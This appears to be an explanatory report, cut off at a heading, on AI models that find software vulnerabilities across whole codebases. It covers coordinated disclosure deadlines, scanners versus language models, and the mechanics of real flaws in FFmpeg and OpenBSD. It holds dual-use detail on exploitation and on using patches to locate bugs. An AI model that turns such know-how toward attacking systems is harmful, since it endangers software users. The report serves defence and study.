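# AI models that find software vulnerabilities by reasoning across whole codebases: the dual-use risk and the limits on access

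## How software flaws are found, exploited and repaired

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break a security rule, for instance by reading another person's files or running commands on someone else's machine. Almost any program of moderate size has some. For decades people have looked for them by reading code and running automatic tools over it. Since April 2026, some of the most capable AI models have been able to read the source code of a large program, find flaws that tools and human reviewers had missed for years, and build working attacks from them. The same model can help maintainers repair their software or help attackers break into it. Some developers have therefore limited who may use these models for security work, though people disagree about how much the limits achieve.

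The dispute depends on what happens to a flaw between the day a programmer writes it and the day the last user installs a repair. An invented example shows the stages.

### A mistake that nobody notices

Suppose a few volunteers maintain a free program that receives readings from weather sensors over the internet, and several manufacturers build this program into devices they sell. Each message from a sensor begins with a number, the length field, which states how many characters follow. The program sets aside room in memory for 100 characters, which is plenty, since no sensor sends more than 60. It then copies as many characters as the length field states, without checking whether that number is larger than 100. Programmers say that such code "trusts" the field.

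For years the mistake does no harm. Genuine sensors always send a correct, small length, and every test passes. But the mistake is still a vulnerability, because anyone on the internet can send the program a message with any number in the length field. If the number is too large, the program writes past the end of the space set aside for the message and overwrites whatever is stored next to it in memory.

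This is a memory-safety error, in which the program reads or writes outside the area of memory meant for the data. The languages C and C++ leave the check to the programmer, and critical software such as operating systems and web browsers relies on them (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Newer languages add the check automatically, but programmers can switch it off where code has to deal directly with hardware, and the errors return there. Many real flaws resemble the invented one. Heartbleed, which was disclosed in 2014 in software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, also relied on a length field without checking it, but the program read too far and sent out the neighbouring contents of memory. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, includes a more recent case in its public list of flaws, in which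 a length field in encrypted PDF files could make the office suite LibreOffice write out of bounds.

In a logic error, the code runs as written but falls short of what the security rules require, with no stray memory access. If the weather program's settings page required a password on one route but not on another, nothing would crash or set off an alarm. Anthropic's list also includes a real case, a complete login bypass in the chat software Rocket.Chat that gave a stranger administrator rights. Logic errors are harder to search for automatically because the program never does anything forbidden in itself, so somebody has to know what the login page is for. They are also harder to confirm, because a checking tool can prove that a program wrote outside its memory, but a claim about intended behaviour requires judgement.

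### Crashing a program and controlling it

Someone who finds the flaw in the weather program will usually start by making a proof of concept, an input that shows the vulnerability is real without gaining control of anything. Here it would be a message with an inflated length field that crashes the program. A crash can be serious in itself, because a stranger who can cause one at will can keep the service offline. But someone who can only crash the program can't read its data or control what it does.

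An exploit is a working program or input that uses the vulnerability to cause a forbidden effect. Attackers most want control, which is possible in principle because the memory next to the message may hold the program's record of what to do next, along with ordinary data. Overwriting that record with random characters stops the program, but well-chosen characters make it continue with the attacker's instructions. Modern systems make this difficult, for example by placing a guard value next to the message space and halting when it changes, or by shuffling the layout of memory so that an attacker can't predict where things are.

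Two old flaws described by Carlini and colleagues had very different consequences. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, let an attacker crash any machine that answered over the network. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, resembled the weather flaw, except that the code checked the length of the incoming data against a limit larger than the space available. The standard defences happened not to cover that piece of code, so anyone on the internet could take complete control of an affected file server.

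Tests of AI systems show the same gap between crashing a program and exploiting it. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps unaided, on 100 real flaws in widely used programs. The strongest agent produced a valid crash for 88 flaws and a working exploit for 20. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported number of vulnerabilities "found" by an AI counts crashes or working exploits.

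### Severity

Once a flaw becomes public, it normally receives a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared international catalogue. It often also receives a severity score, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from NIST, the American standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, gives the bands for version 3 of the scale: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. The weather flaw would typically score 7.5 if it let any stranger crash the program but do nothing more, and 9.8 if it let them take the program over.

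NIST says that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The scores in its database rate the severity of the flaw itself, without accounting for whether anyone is attacking it or how much a given organisation depends on the program. Writing for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Silvanovich (2026) says in *Policy and Disclosure* that severity affects the damage to users but not the chance that attackers will find the flaw.

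Scoring flaws also takes skilled labour, and there are too few people to score them all. Submissions to the CVE catalogue rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry and began analysing only those that met its priority criteria. Most of the rise in submissions came before the AI models this report covers, and it has not slowed since. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, more than double the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

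The number of flaws counted as severe also depends a good deal on who rates them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that one of the company's models had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical.

### The report and the 90-day limit

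Until the finder reports it, the weather flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to those who could repair it. The name refers to the zero days they have had to fix it. Users have no patch to install and can rely only on general precautions.

Coordinated disclosure is the industry's standard compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and keeping it secret. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers and sets a date on which the details will become public, whether or not a repair is ready. Immediate publication would warn users but also reveal the flaw to attackers before a repair exists, while secrecy would leave users exposed to the next person who finds it.

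Reporting a software flaw well takes work. After Anthropic used a Claude model to find its first flaw in the Firefox browser, one researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate machine with the latest version, and two colleagues checked it again. The team then filed it with Mozilla, Firefox's maker, with a description and a proposed fix. By the time they had finished, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

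Researchers who find a flaw usually give maintainers 90 days to repair it before publishing the details. If a patch comes sooner, by convention the details follow about 45 days after it. The deadline keeps maintainers from putting off the repair indefinitely, and the delay after a patch gives users time to update. Researchers vary these terms and make exceptions. Project Zero's "90+30" rule from 2021 gave maintainers 90 days to repair the flaw and users another 30 to install the repair. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 extra days to a maintainer who is making progress, and cuts the whole period to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

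The 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the flaw in the meantime. In November 2026, two of the best-known finders, Project Zero and Anthropic, announced shorter deadlines within three days of each other. From February 2027, Project Zero will publish flaws 60 days after reporting them, and from January 2028 it will cut that to 30 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. The main reason both give is that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic adds that it already sees more flaws being rediscovered, but it publishes no figure.

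A serious objection to deadlines is that they don't create the people needed to meet them. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted by ITPro, expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". Software makers told Project Zero much the same before it settled its timetable, and warned that a strict deadline could lead them to fix a minor flaw that had a deadline before a worse one that didn't. Project Zero is shortening its limit in steps for this reason. Volunteers like those behind the weather program may still be unable to keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects, some without outside checking, and knew of patches for 629.

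### What a patch gives away

If the volunteers do keep up, they add a single line that compares the length field with the space available and rejects the message if the number is too large. Once they publish the fix, the flaw is an N-day, which means it is public and patched but still present on every machine that has not installed the update.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers. Anyone can compare the old version with the new one, and the added line shows exactly where the flaw was and what the program failed to check. Carlini and colleagues write that "the patch itself is a roadmap to the bug". They add that N-days (flaws that are already publicly known) cause a large share of the real harm and are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, since the attacker already knows that the flaw exists.

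Attackers can get a long head start on flaws in open-source software. In *PoCEvolve*, Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 26,803 catalogued flaws whose repairs they could retrieve from the code-hosting site GitHub. In 97.1% of cases the repair was visible in the public code before anyone announced the flaw, by a median of 18 days. During that time an attacker who watches the code can learn of the flaw before users who rely on the announcement know that they urgently need to update.

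Keeping the source code secret doesn't stop attackers from using a patch to exploit the flaw it fixes. Wijayadi and colleagues gave their agents only compiled programs, the form in which most users receive software. On a subset of 20 flaws, the best agent exploited two when it had only the old version and five when it also had the patched one. Twenty cases are too few to establish how much the patch helps, but one would expect it to help.

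Silvanovich goes further and argues that defenders should now assume no delay between a patch and an attack built from it, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect model. It looks too pessimistic for the average flaw, given that the best agent in CyberBinGym failed to exploit four in five. It is easier to justify as a planning rule, since defenders can't know in advance which flaws will be exploited quickly. Project Zero has accordingly dropped its 30 extra days, arguing that they gave users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details. Both organisations agree that flaws no longer stay private for long, but they disagree about whether withholding the details still helps users.

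A weather device is not repaired until the update is installed on it. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls the first part of the wait the "upstream patch gap", the time between the volunteers publishing their fix and the manufacturers building it into their products. This gap can last for months. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) built working attacks on Android from 17 publicly patched flaws in Linux, which Android is built on, and found that the patches had taken a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones.

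### Dual use

A thief could find the flaw by the same steps as the well-meaning finder: reading the code, noticing the missing check, and sending the oversized message to a copy of the program on a private machine to see whether it crashes. Their actions differ only afterwards, when the well-meaning finder writes to the volunteers and the thief looks for devices to attack. Searching for flaws is dual-use because the work is the same whoever does it, and the searcher's purpose shows only in what they do next.

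Writing exploits doesn't reliably distinguish attackers from defenders either, because defenders also use them. Carlini and colleagues read the FreeBSD code and thought the standard defences would make its flaw harmless. They learned otherwise only because their model wrote a working exploit. Tran and colleagues want proofs of concept so that users can test whether they are affected and whether the patch works. Some behaviour does hint at purpose, since trying an attack on a stranger's live server looks quite different from testing one's own copy. But anyone can get a copy of open-source software, so an attacker can test an exploit on it just as a defender would.

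Security tools have long helped both attackers and defenders. When researchers first ran fuzzers (programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to software and watch for crashes) on a large scale, some people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers did, but that fuzzers still became a standard part of defence. They expect AI models to eventually become one too, after a difficult period.

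The question became pressing in April 2026 because these arrangements had developed when skilled people were scarce. A flaw could stay secret for 90 days because few others could find it, and users had some time to install a published patch because a skilled researcher needed days to weeks to turn it into an attack. On 7 April Anthropic described a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find zero-days and write exploits for them with no human help after the first request. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. The ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning, which other developers were also making, so there was limited time to decide who should have such a model first. By November Project Zero was finding several vulnerabilities a week in programs where it had once found a few a year.

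## What rule-based scanners and fuzzers can detect

For decades, programmers have automated the search for flaws, mostly with two kinds of tool. A rule-based scanner reads source code without running it and looks for patterns or data flows that its developers have described in advance. The industry calls this static application security testing, or SAST. A fuzzer runs the program and checks whether it crashes. Both catch many serious flaws, and the better scanners do far more than search for suspicious words. But each method misses some kinds of flaw because of how it works.

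### Matching patterns

The simplest scanners compare code with patterns that describe known mistakes. The scanner turns each file into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the instructions nest inside one another, and checks every part of the tree against its patterns. One pattern might describe a password written directly into the code, and another a call to an encryption method that researchers have broken. When part of the tree matches, the scanner reports the file and line. Spacing and comments don't affect the matching, and scanning the same code again gives the same results.

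A rule that reports every copy of variable length would catch the weather program's unchecked length field, but it would also report every copy whose length the programmer had checked ten lines earlier or in another file. To separate the two cases, the tool has to work out where the length came from and what happened to it before the copy.

### Following data through the program

Taint analysis checks whether data from outsiders can reach a dangerous operation. Suppose a weather program has a web page where visitors search for a station by name, and it pastes the name into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name could change what the database does, an attack called SQL injection. To find such flaws, a scanner's developers list the sources, where outsiders' data enters a program, and the sinks, the operations that are dangerous with such data. They also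 list the functions that make the data safe. The scanner marks everything that comes from a source as tainted. If the code copies a tainted value or joins it to another, the result is tainted too, and a listed cleaning function removes the mark. If a tainted value reaches a sink, the scanner raises an alert and shows the whole path.

Within one function, the tool only has to go through the instructions in order. To work across functions, it also maps which functions call which and summarises each one, recording for example that its result is tainted whenever its second input is. It can then apply the summary at every call, including calls from other files. A good scanner can do this well. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), Tal, Liu and colleagues tested Snyk Code, a commercial scanner, on 62 flaws in web applications where the dangerous data passed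 through more than one file, and it found 49 of them.

Scanners tend to lose track of data at the edge of the code they can analyse. To follow data through an outside library, a scanner needs a description of what that library does. Scanners also often lose data that travels from the server to the visitor's browser, where a different program in a different language handles it. In the same test, AI tools reported seven real flaws that Snyk Code had missed. In six of them the data passed through outside libraries, and in four it crossed from server to browser; some did both. Tal and colleagues reported all seven to the scanner's developers, and by late October an updated rule caught one of them.

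Scanners find only flaws that someone has described, which matters most for logic errors. In the weather program, one route to the settings page skips the password check, and an attacker can use it without any tainted data reaching a sink. A team could write a rule that every route to the settings must check the password, but only if it had thought of that requirement. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) make this point about their employer, Airbnb, in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*. Many flaws there involve permission systems that exist only inside the company, so nobody outside could have written rules for them.

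### Why no analyser can be perfect

Better rules can reduce mistakes but never eliminate them. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will write out of bounds. Suppose one could. Take any program and build a second one that runs the original in a sealed simulation, where the original's own mistakes do no harm, and then deliberately writes out of bounds. The second program commits the error only if the original finishes, so the detector could tell us whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

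A tool that always gives an answer must therefore be wrong about some programs. Its designers can have it warn whenever it can't rule out a flaw, which leads to false alarms, or only when it has strong evidence, which leads to missed flaws. Rice's theorem also applies to language models, since they are programs, but it doesn't predict how often a tool will be wrong on real software.

Measurements suggest that a scanner's false alarms can far outnumber its correct results. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java*, ran GitHub's scanner CodeQL on 167 program versions, each with a known flaw. The ten rules that raised the most false alarms produced 19,456 alerts unconnected to the known flaws and only eight correct results. These figures overstate the problem, because they cover only the noisiest rules and count an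 alert as false even if it pointed to some other real flaw. In a manual review of 500 false alarms, 37% came from code that had already checked or restricted the data in a way the rule didn't recognise, 29% were in harmless settings such as test code, and 28% involved data from people or systems that the program had good reason to trust.

Sajadi and colleagues then rewrote the rules to recognise these situations. The new versions removed 82% of the false alarms the researchers had studied, but only 16% of all the paths and locations the ten rules had reported. They also lost one of the eight correct results. What counts as safe varies by project, so somebody has to adapt the rules to each one. AI coding agents managed this in more than half of 50 test cases with the researchers' rules as a template, and in 28% without it.

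### Fuzzing

A fuzzer needs no description of the mistake. Purely random data rarely gets far, because most programs reject it at the first check. Modern fuzzers are therefore coverage-guided, which means they track which parts of the code each input reaches. The fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs, such as genuine sensor messages. It alters one slightly by changing, deleting or repeating some of its characters, then runs the program on the result. If the altered input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Otherwise, it usually discards it. After millions of rounds, the fuzzer has a collection of inputs that reach deep into the program.

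This would expose the weather flaw quickly, because one change to the length field is enough to crash the program. Carlini and colleagues say that almost all such trivial flaws are gone from the most heavily checked software, and that the remaining flaws are hard to find almost by definition.

Fuzzing detects a flaw only if it produces a visible failure. Testers can make memory errors visible by adding a detector that stops the program at the first invalid access. But a settings page that opens without a password looks like a successful request, so the fuzzer doesn't report it. Testers can add a check for this too, but then they again have to describe the flaw in advance.

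The fuzzer must also produce an input that reaches the flaw. If a program accepts only messages that begin with one particular four-byte value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Testers can help by giving the fuzzer a list of expected values or a description of the file format. Helping it is harder when the flaw depends on a combination of conditions that nobody has thought of.

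### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution calculates the input instead of guessing it. The tool treats the input as an unknown, like x in algebra, and records every condition x must meet for the program to reach a given point. It then passes these conditions to a solver, a program that searches for a value meeting all of them. In the weather program, the path to the copying step puts no upper limit on the length field. The tool adds the condition that the length exceeds the 100 characters available, and the solver finds an example such as 101. The four-byte value that defeats random guessing is also easy to find, because it appears in the program's comparison.

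Symbolic execution is difficult because a program can have so many paths. Every yes-or-no decision that depends on the input can double the number, so 30 independent decisions in a row give more than a billion paths. Loops are worse, because each possible number of repetitions is a separate path. Tools therefore limit how far they explore, or use a fuzzer for most of the exploration and symbolic execution only where the fuzzer stops making progress. Either way, large parts of a big program remain unexplored.

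### A flaw that escaped for 16 years

A flaw in FFmpeg shows how these limits can combine. FFmpeg is a free library for reading and writing video, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. Carlini and colleagues describe it as one of the most thoroughly tested software projects in the world, and researchers have written papers on fuzzing libraries like it. Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw in the code that decodes H.264, a common video format.

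H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore numbers the slices and keeps a table of which slice each position in the frame belongs to. The slice counter is a 32-bit number, which can run into the billions, but the table's entries have only 16 bits, so they can't go above 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 to mean "no slice".

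If a frame contains 65,536 slices, one of them has the number 65,535. When the decoder reaches a block in that slice at the edge of the picture, it compares the slice's number with the table entry for the position next to it. No block exists there, and the entry still has its "no owner" value, which is also 65,535. The decoder therefore treats the missing neighbour as real and writes outside its memory.

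Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never comes close. Since every slice holds at least one block, a well-formed frame with that many slices would need almost 17 million pixels, about eight times the number in full high definition. A fuzzer is unlikely to build one through small random changes, and coverage gives it almost no guidance, because slice 40,000 runs through the same code as slice 400. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, records roughly how often each step ran, but it treats all counts of 128 or more as the same.

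Reading the code line by line doesn't help much either, because the mistake exists only in the combination of lines that are each reasonable. Counting slices in a 32-bit number is normal, and so is storing small numbers in a 16-bit table to save memory. C programmers routinely fill such tables with 65,535, and the comparison between neighbours is correct as long as no slice has that number. A scanner could warn whenever a program stores a 32-bit number in 16 bits, but programs do this constantly and usually safely. Taint analysis would probably miss the danger because no number from the video file ends up in the counter. The file only determines how many times the program adds one to it, and many scanners don't track that kind of influence. Symbolic execution would have to follow the decoder through tens of thousands of slices, with many decisions in each.

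The underlying mistake dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers first added H.264 support. It became a vulnerability in 2010, when they reorganised the code. The change note *h264* (Niedermayer, 2013) records a March 2013 repair to how FFmpeg cleared the same table, made after two researchers found a different out-of-bounds error there. The repair did not fix the "no owner" mistake.

The flaw is not very severe. It lets an attacker crash the decoder and write a few bytes out of bounds, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. They argue that its long survival shows that language models differ in kind from earlier methods, which seems too strong a claim on this evidence. A tester could have made a fuzzer generate frames with an extremely large number of slices, but apparently nobody thought to in 16 years. Anyone who now knows the flaw can write a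 rule to detect others like it.

### Scanners and models on the same code

One striking flaw isn't enough to establish which method finds more. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared scanners with language models or measured models alone, but they mostly used web and business software, so they provide little evidence about memory errors in C programs like FFmpeg.

*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025), an early comparison, tested three models and three scanners on 63 planted or collected flaws in ten C# projects. GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 each found between 48 and 55 flaws, while Snyk Code found 42, CodeQL 21 and SonarQube 13. SonarQube and CodeQL had lower rates of false reports, at 13% and 19%, against 21% to 26% for the models. The models also got the line numbers wrong. But each project had at most ten files and about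 5,300 characters, so a model could read a whole project at once, which is much easier than searching a large program.

Models of the same period did much worse on full-sized software. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested two coding agents on 11 Python web applications totaling more than 800,000 lines of code. Anthropic's Claude Code found 46 real flaws, but 86% of its reports were false. OpenAI's Codex found 21, and 82% of its reports were false. Claude Code did best on missing permission checks, where 13 of its 59 reports were right, and worst on SQL injection, where 2 of 38 were right. Finding SQL injection involves tracking data through a program, which scanners do well. Semgrep sells a scanner but didn't run it alongside the agents, so the test can't show which would have found more. The models were from mid-2025 and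 are now well out of date.

Of two studies from June 2026, one favours a rule-based scanner and the other a language model, but both tests were narrow. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), Yohn, Flancher and colleagues tested agents built on three open models that could run on a gaming laptop, and judged them unfit to replace Bandit, a free scanner for Python. But they used Bandit's own reports as the correct answers, so any flaw an agent found that Bandit had missed would have counted against the agent. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) covers four add-ons for the website software WordPress, each with a known flaw. Semgrep's free rules found none of the flaws, while a method based on a language model found three. The study notes that better rules might have found more.

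The test by Tal and colleagues is the most informative because it uses recent models, whole applications and strict scoring. They ran Snyk Code and several AI tools on 20 web applications with 108 flaws, all of which they had shown to be exploitable. A tool got credit for a flaw only if it located, to within two lines, both where the dangerous data entered and where it did harm. The table compares Snyk Code with the best AI set-up in the main test, Claude Code running the model Opus 5.

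| | Snyk Code | Claude Code with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws (108) | 89 | 85 |
| Flaws within one file (46) | 40 | 32 |
| Flaws across several files (62) | 49 | 53 |
| Missing permission checks and similar errors (3) | 0 | 3 |
| Links that can send visitors to a malicious site (11) | 11 | 5 |
| Reports in the tested categories that matched a listed flaw | 89 of 129 | 85 of 105 |

The difference in the total is too small to mean much, and some of it comes from the instructions rather than the model. The prompt for Claude Code's built-in security review excludes one category of flaw and allows the model to report two others only when it is extremely confident. With a general instruction to audit the code, the same model found 93 of 105 flaws in 19 of the applications, compared with 87 for Snyk Code. This was a single extra run, but it suggests that an AI tool may score low partly because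 its makers instructed it not to report some flaws.

The comparison may be biased in either direction. Every author works for Snyk. AI models planted many of the flaws, and some of those models came from the same families as the ones tested, which may have made the flaws easier for the AI tools to recognise. Some of the instructions for planting flaws included examples from a Snyk database, which may have helped Snyk Code.

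The scanner was fast and consistent. It checked all 20 applications in eight minutes, while the AI tools that were scored the same way took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours. It also gave identical results in three runs. Tal and colleagues ran each AI tool only once per application in the main test, so they couldn't measure its consistency. But a year earlier, Semgrep had found that three identical runs of an agent on one application produced three, six and eleven reports, which only partly overlapped. A team that relies on a single run could easily miss something that another run would find.

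Flaws from a company's own records better show how models perform on code that nobody wrote for a test. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri gave models Airbnb code as it stood before the company repaired confirmed flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 69% of 49 flaws when it searched the whole repository. In a separate test with 40 flaws, where models reviewed only the change that had introduced each one, GPT-5.5 found 57%. The study didn't compare the models with a scanner, but it shows that they can find many flaws that depend on a company's internal rules, though they miss a good share of them.

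The firms that sell scanners recommend using scanners and models together, but some evidence supports this. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) reports that its combined product finds three and a half times as many real flaws as a carefully instructed model alone. It attributes this to the scanner telling the model where to look, because models alone miss up to 90% of the points where an application accepts requests. This is a company's claim about its own product. In the Snyk test, the scanner and Claude Code together found 101 of the 108 flaws, as many as all seven comparably scored tools combined. Opus 5 beat Snyk Code when given the more general instruction, but Snyk Code still found five flaws that Opus 5 missed.

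## How a model reasons about a whole codebase

In October 2024, an AI agent called Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used free database program. Google's Project Zero had built the agent with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

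The Big Sleep team gave its agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. Human researchers often work this way, because a mistake made in one place tends to turn up elsewhere. After reading the change, the agent guessed that SQLite mishandled some conditions in database queries. Its first test failed because it needed an extension that was missing from the team's copy, so the agent searched the code for another feature that would exercise the same part of the program. The new test crashed SQLite, though the fault was slightly different from the one the agent had been looking for. One function treated the value -1, which marks a special case, as an ordinary column number. The agent's account of the problem was vague until it had the crash to work from, and then became accurate.

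Project Zero made only modest claims about the result. A fuzzer missed the same flaw in 150 hours of processor time, but the team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably do at least as well as the agent. In 2025, Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw. According to Google's *A summer of security*, only attackers knew about it. Big Sleep again had a lead to follow, this time from Google's threat researchers.

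DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested automatic systems on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. In August 2025, seven finalists had about 143 hours to search real C and Java programs containing 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted. Together the systems found 54 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws the organisers didn't know about. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25 in *SoK*, a later study of the contest.

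The total overstates the language models' contribution. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzers alone could expose 34 of the 63 flaws. The contest systems found 22 of the other 29, and the researchers give most of the credit to language models, which could work out a complicated file format from the source code or produce an input that satisfied several conditions at once. But for 15 of those 22 flaws, the system only had to examine a recent change to the program, of between 163 and 1,407 lines. The contest therefore provided little evidence that a model could find such flaws when it had to search a whole program.

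Claude Mythos Preview doesn't need such a narrow starting point. According to Anthropic, about 50 partner organisations had used it by 22 May 2026 to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.6.

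### Forming and testing a hypothesis

In whole-codebase reasoning, a model forms and tests a hypothesis about a flaw using facts from several files or components and what the code is meant to do. For example, an agent might suspect that the weather program copies the message without first limiting the length field. To test this, it would have to trace the length back to the network, look for a check in every file the length passes through, and send an oversized message to a running copy of the program.

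Reasoning about a whole codebase requires more than a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A long window helps, but an operating system has millions of lines of code, far more than the models described here can hold. A model can also fail to connect two pieces of code that together create a flaw, even when both are in its window.

Reasoning about a codebase also differs from running a scanner, which applies rules its developers wrote before they had seen the program. An agent can use a scanner as one of its tools. Five of the seven finalists in DARPA's contest combined language models with scanners such as CodeQL to pick out suspicious code. But the agent can then form a hypothesis about the program that the scanner's rules don't cover.

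Recall of known flaws is harder to rule out. Models learn from public code and old bug reports, so a model that reports a famous flaw may be reproducing it from its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore judge their model mainly by zero-days, which it could not have memorised because no reports of them had been published. A model may still match new code to an old mistake, as Big Sleep's team asked it to do. It seems unreasonable to count this against the model, because human experts do the same and the model still has to show that the new code is vulnerable.

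### The search procedure

Carlini and colleagues describe a simple scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts. The scaffold puts the program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines a few constants gets a 1, while one that interprets data from the internet or checks users' passwords may get a 5. The search starts with the highest-rated files and works down.

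Each agent then receives one file to focus on and a short request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, forms a hypothesis and runs the program to test it. If the result is unclear, the agent can add instructions that print what the program is doing, or use a debugger, which pauses the program so that the agent can inspect its memory. It repeats these steps as often as necessary. At the end, it either reports that it found nothing or describes a flaw, with a proof of concept and instructions for reproducing it.

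Giving each agent a different file keeps hundreds of them from finding the same obvious flaw. But the rest of the source code is in the same environment, and an agent can open any of it. In the weather program, the file that receives messages passes the length field to a function in another file. An agent that started with the first file would open the second, find the copying step, and search the project for a check that might make the copy safe. It looks beyond its starting file by following the code, so it might read only five files out of several thousand.

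With this approach, an agent can follow the wrong lead, and every agent could miss a flaw that arises from how two files interact if neither looks suspicious by itself. The initial rating could also put the crucial file near the bottom of the list.

Finally, another agent running the same model receives each report and decides whether the flaw is real and worth attention. Carlini and colleagues use this step to remove reports that are correct but describe minor problems almost no user would encounter. The second agent's judgment is weaker evidence than a crash, since both agents may misread the code in the same way. People therefore review the most serious findings before Anthropic reports them.

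Some of the success comes from thoroughness rather than insight. Carlini and colleagues say that the FreeBSD flaw survived for 17 years partly because people easily skip such code, assuming somebody must have checked it already. Agents are cheap enough to run on every important file, including those an expert would skip.

### An impossible pair of conditions

Finding the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD required connecting several details that were each harmless alone. The flaw is in how OpenBSD handles TCP, the protocol that most internet services use to make sure data arrives complete. The sender numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver reports which ones have arrived. In 1998, OpenBSD's developers added an option that lets the receiver confirm separate ranges, so the sender only has to resend what is missing. The sender keeps a list of gaps, the stretches of data that the receiver hasn't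 confirmed.

When a new confirmation arrives, OpenBSD deletes any gap that the confirmation fills. If the confirmation shows that later data is missing, OpenBSD adds a new gap to the end of the list. Before doing either, it checks that the end of the confirmed range lies within the data it has sent, but it doesn't check the start. This is usually harmless because confirming bytes -5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10.

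The code also doesn't handle a single confirmation that deletes the only gap on the list and then adds another. OpenBSD tries to attach the new gap to the one it has just deleted, and the machine crashes. It appears impossible for one confirmation to do both, because no ordinary number meets both requirements for where the confirmed range starts. To delete the gap, the range must start at or before the gap's beginning. To add another, it must start after the highest byte already confirmed, which lies beyond the gap.

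TCP's sequence numbers start again from zero after a little over four billion, so OpenBSD compares two of them as people compare hours on a clock, by taking the shorter way round. Eleven o'clock comes before one o'clock because it is only two hours back. This method works when the numbers are close together, as they always are in genuine traffic, but fails when they are nearly half a circle apart. Half past seven, for example, counts as before one o'clock, because it is five and a half hours back, and also as after two o'clock, because it is five and a half hours forward.

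Because OpenBSD doesn't check the start of the range, an attacker can choose a number that far away. Both comparisons then come out true, OpenBSD deletes the only gap and tries to add another, and the machine crashes. The wrong answers come from integer overflow, in which the result of a subtraction is too large for the space that holds it and turns from positive to negative.

A reviewer could have noticed any one of these details and reasonably ignored it. The missing check does nothing by itself, the crash looks unreachable, and the comparison is correct for real traffic. Mythos Preview had to connect all three to find the flaw. But they interact in a single function, so the finding is better evidence of the model's ability to combine facts than of its ability to follow code across many files.

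The search cost less than $20,000 for about a thousand runs over OpenBSD. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anyone looking for a flaw this serious in OpenBSD should budget for something closer to the cost of the whole search. The same runs also produced several dozen other findings, most of them less serious. If there were 50 findings in all, they cost at most $400 each on average. These figures seem to exclude the labour of the people who checked the results.

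### Across components and without source code

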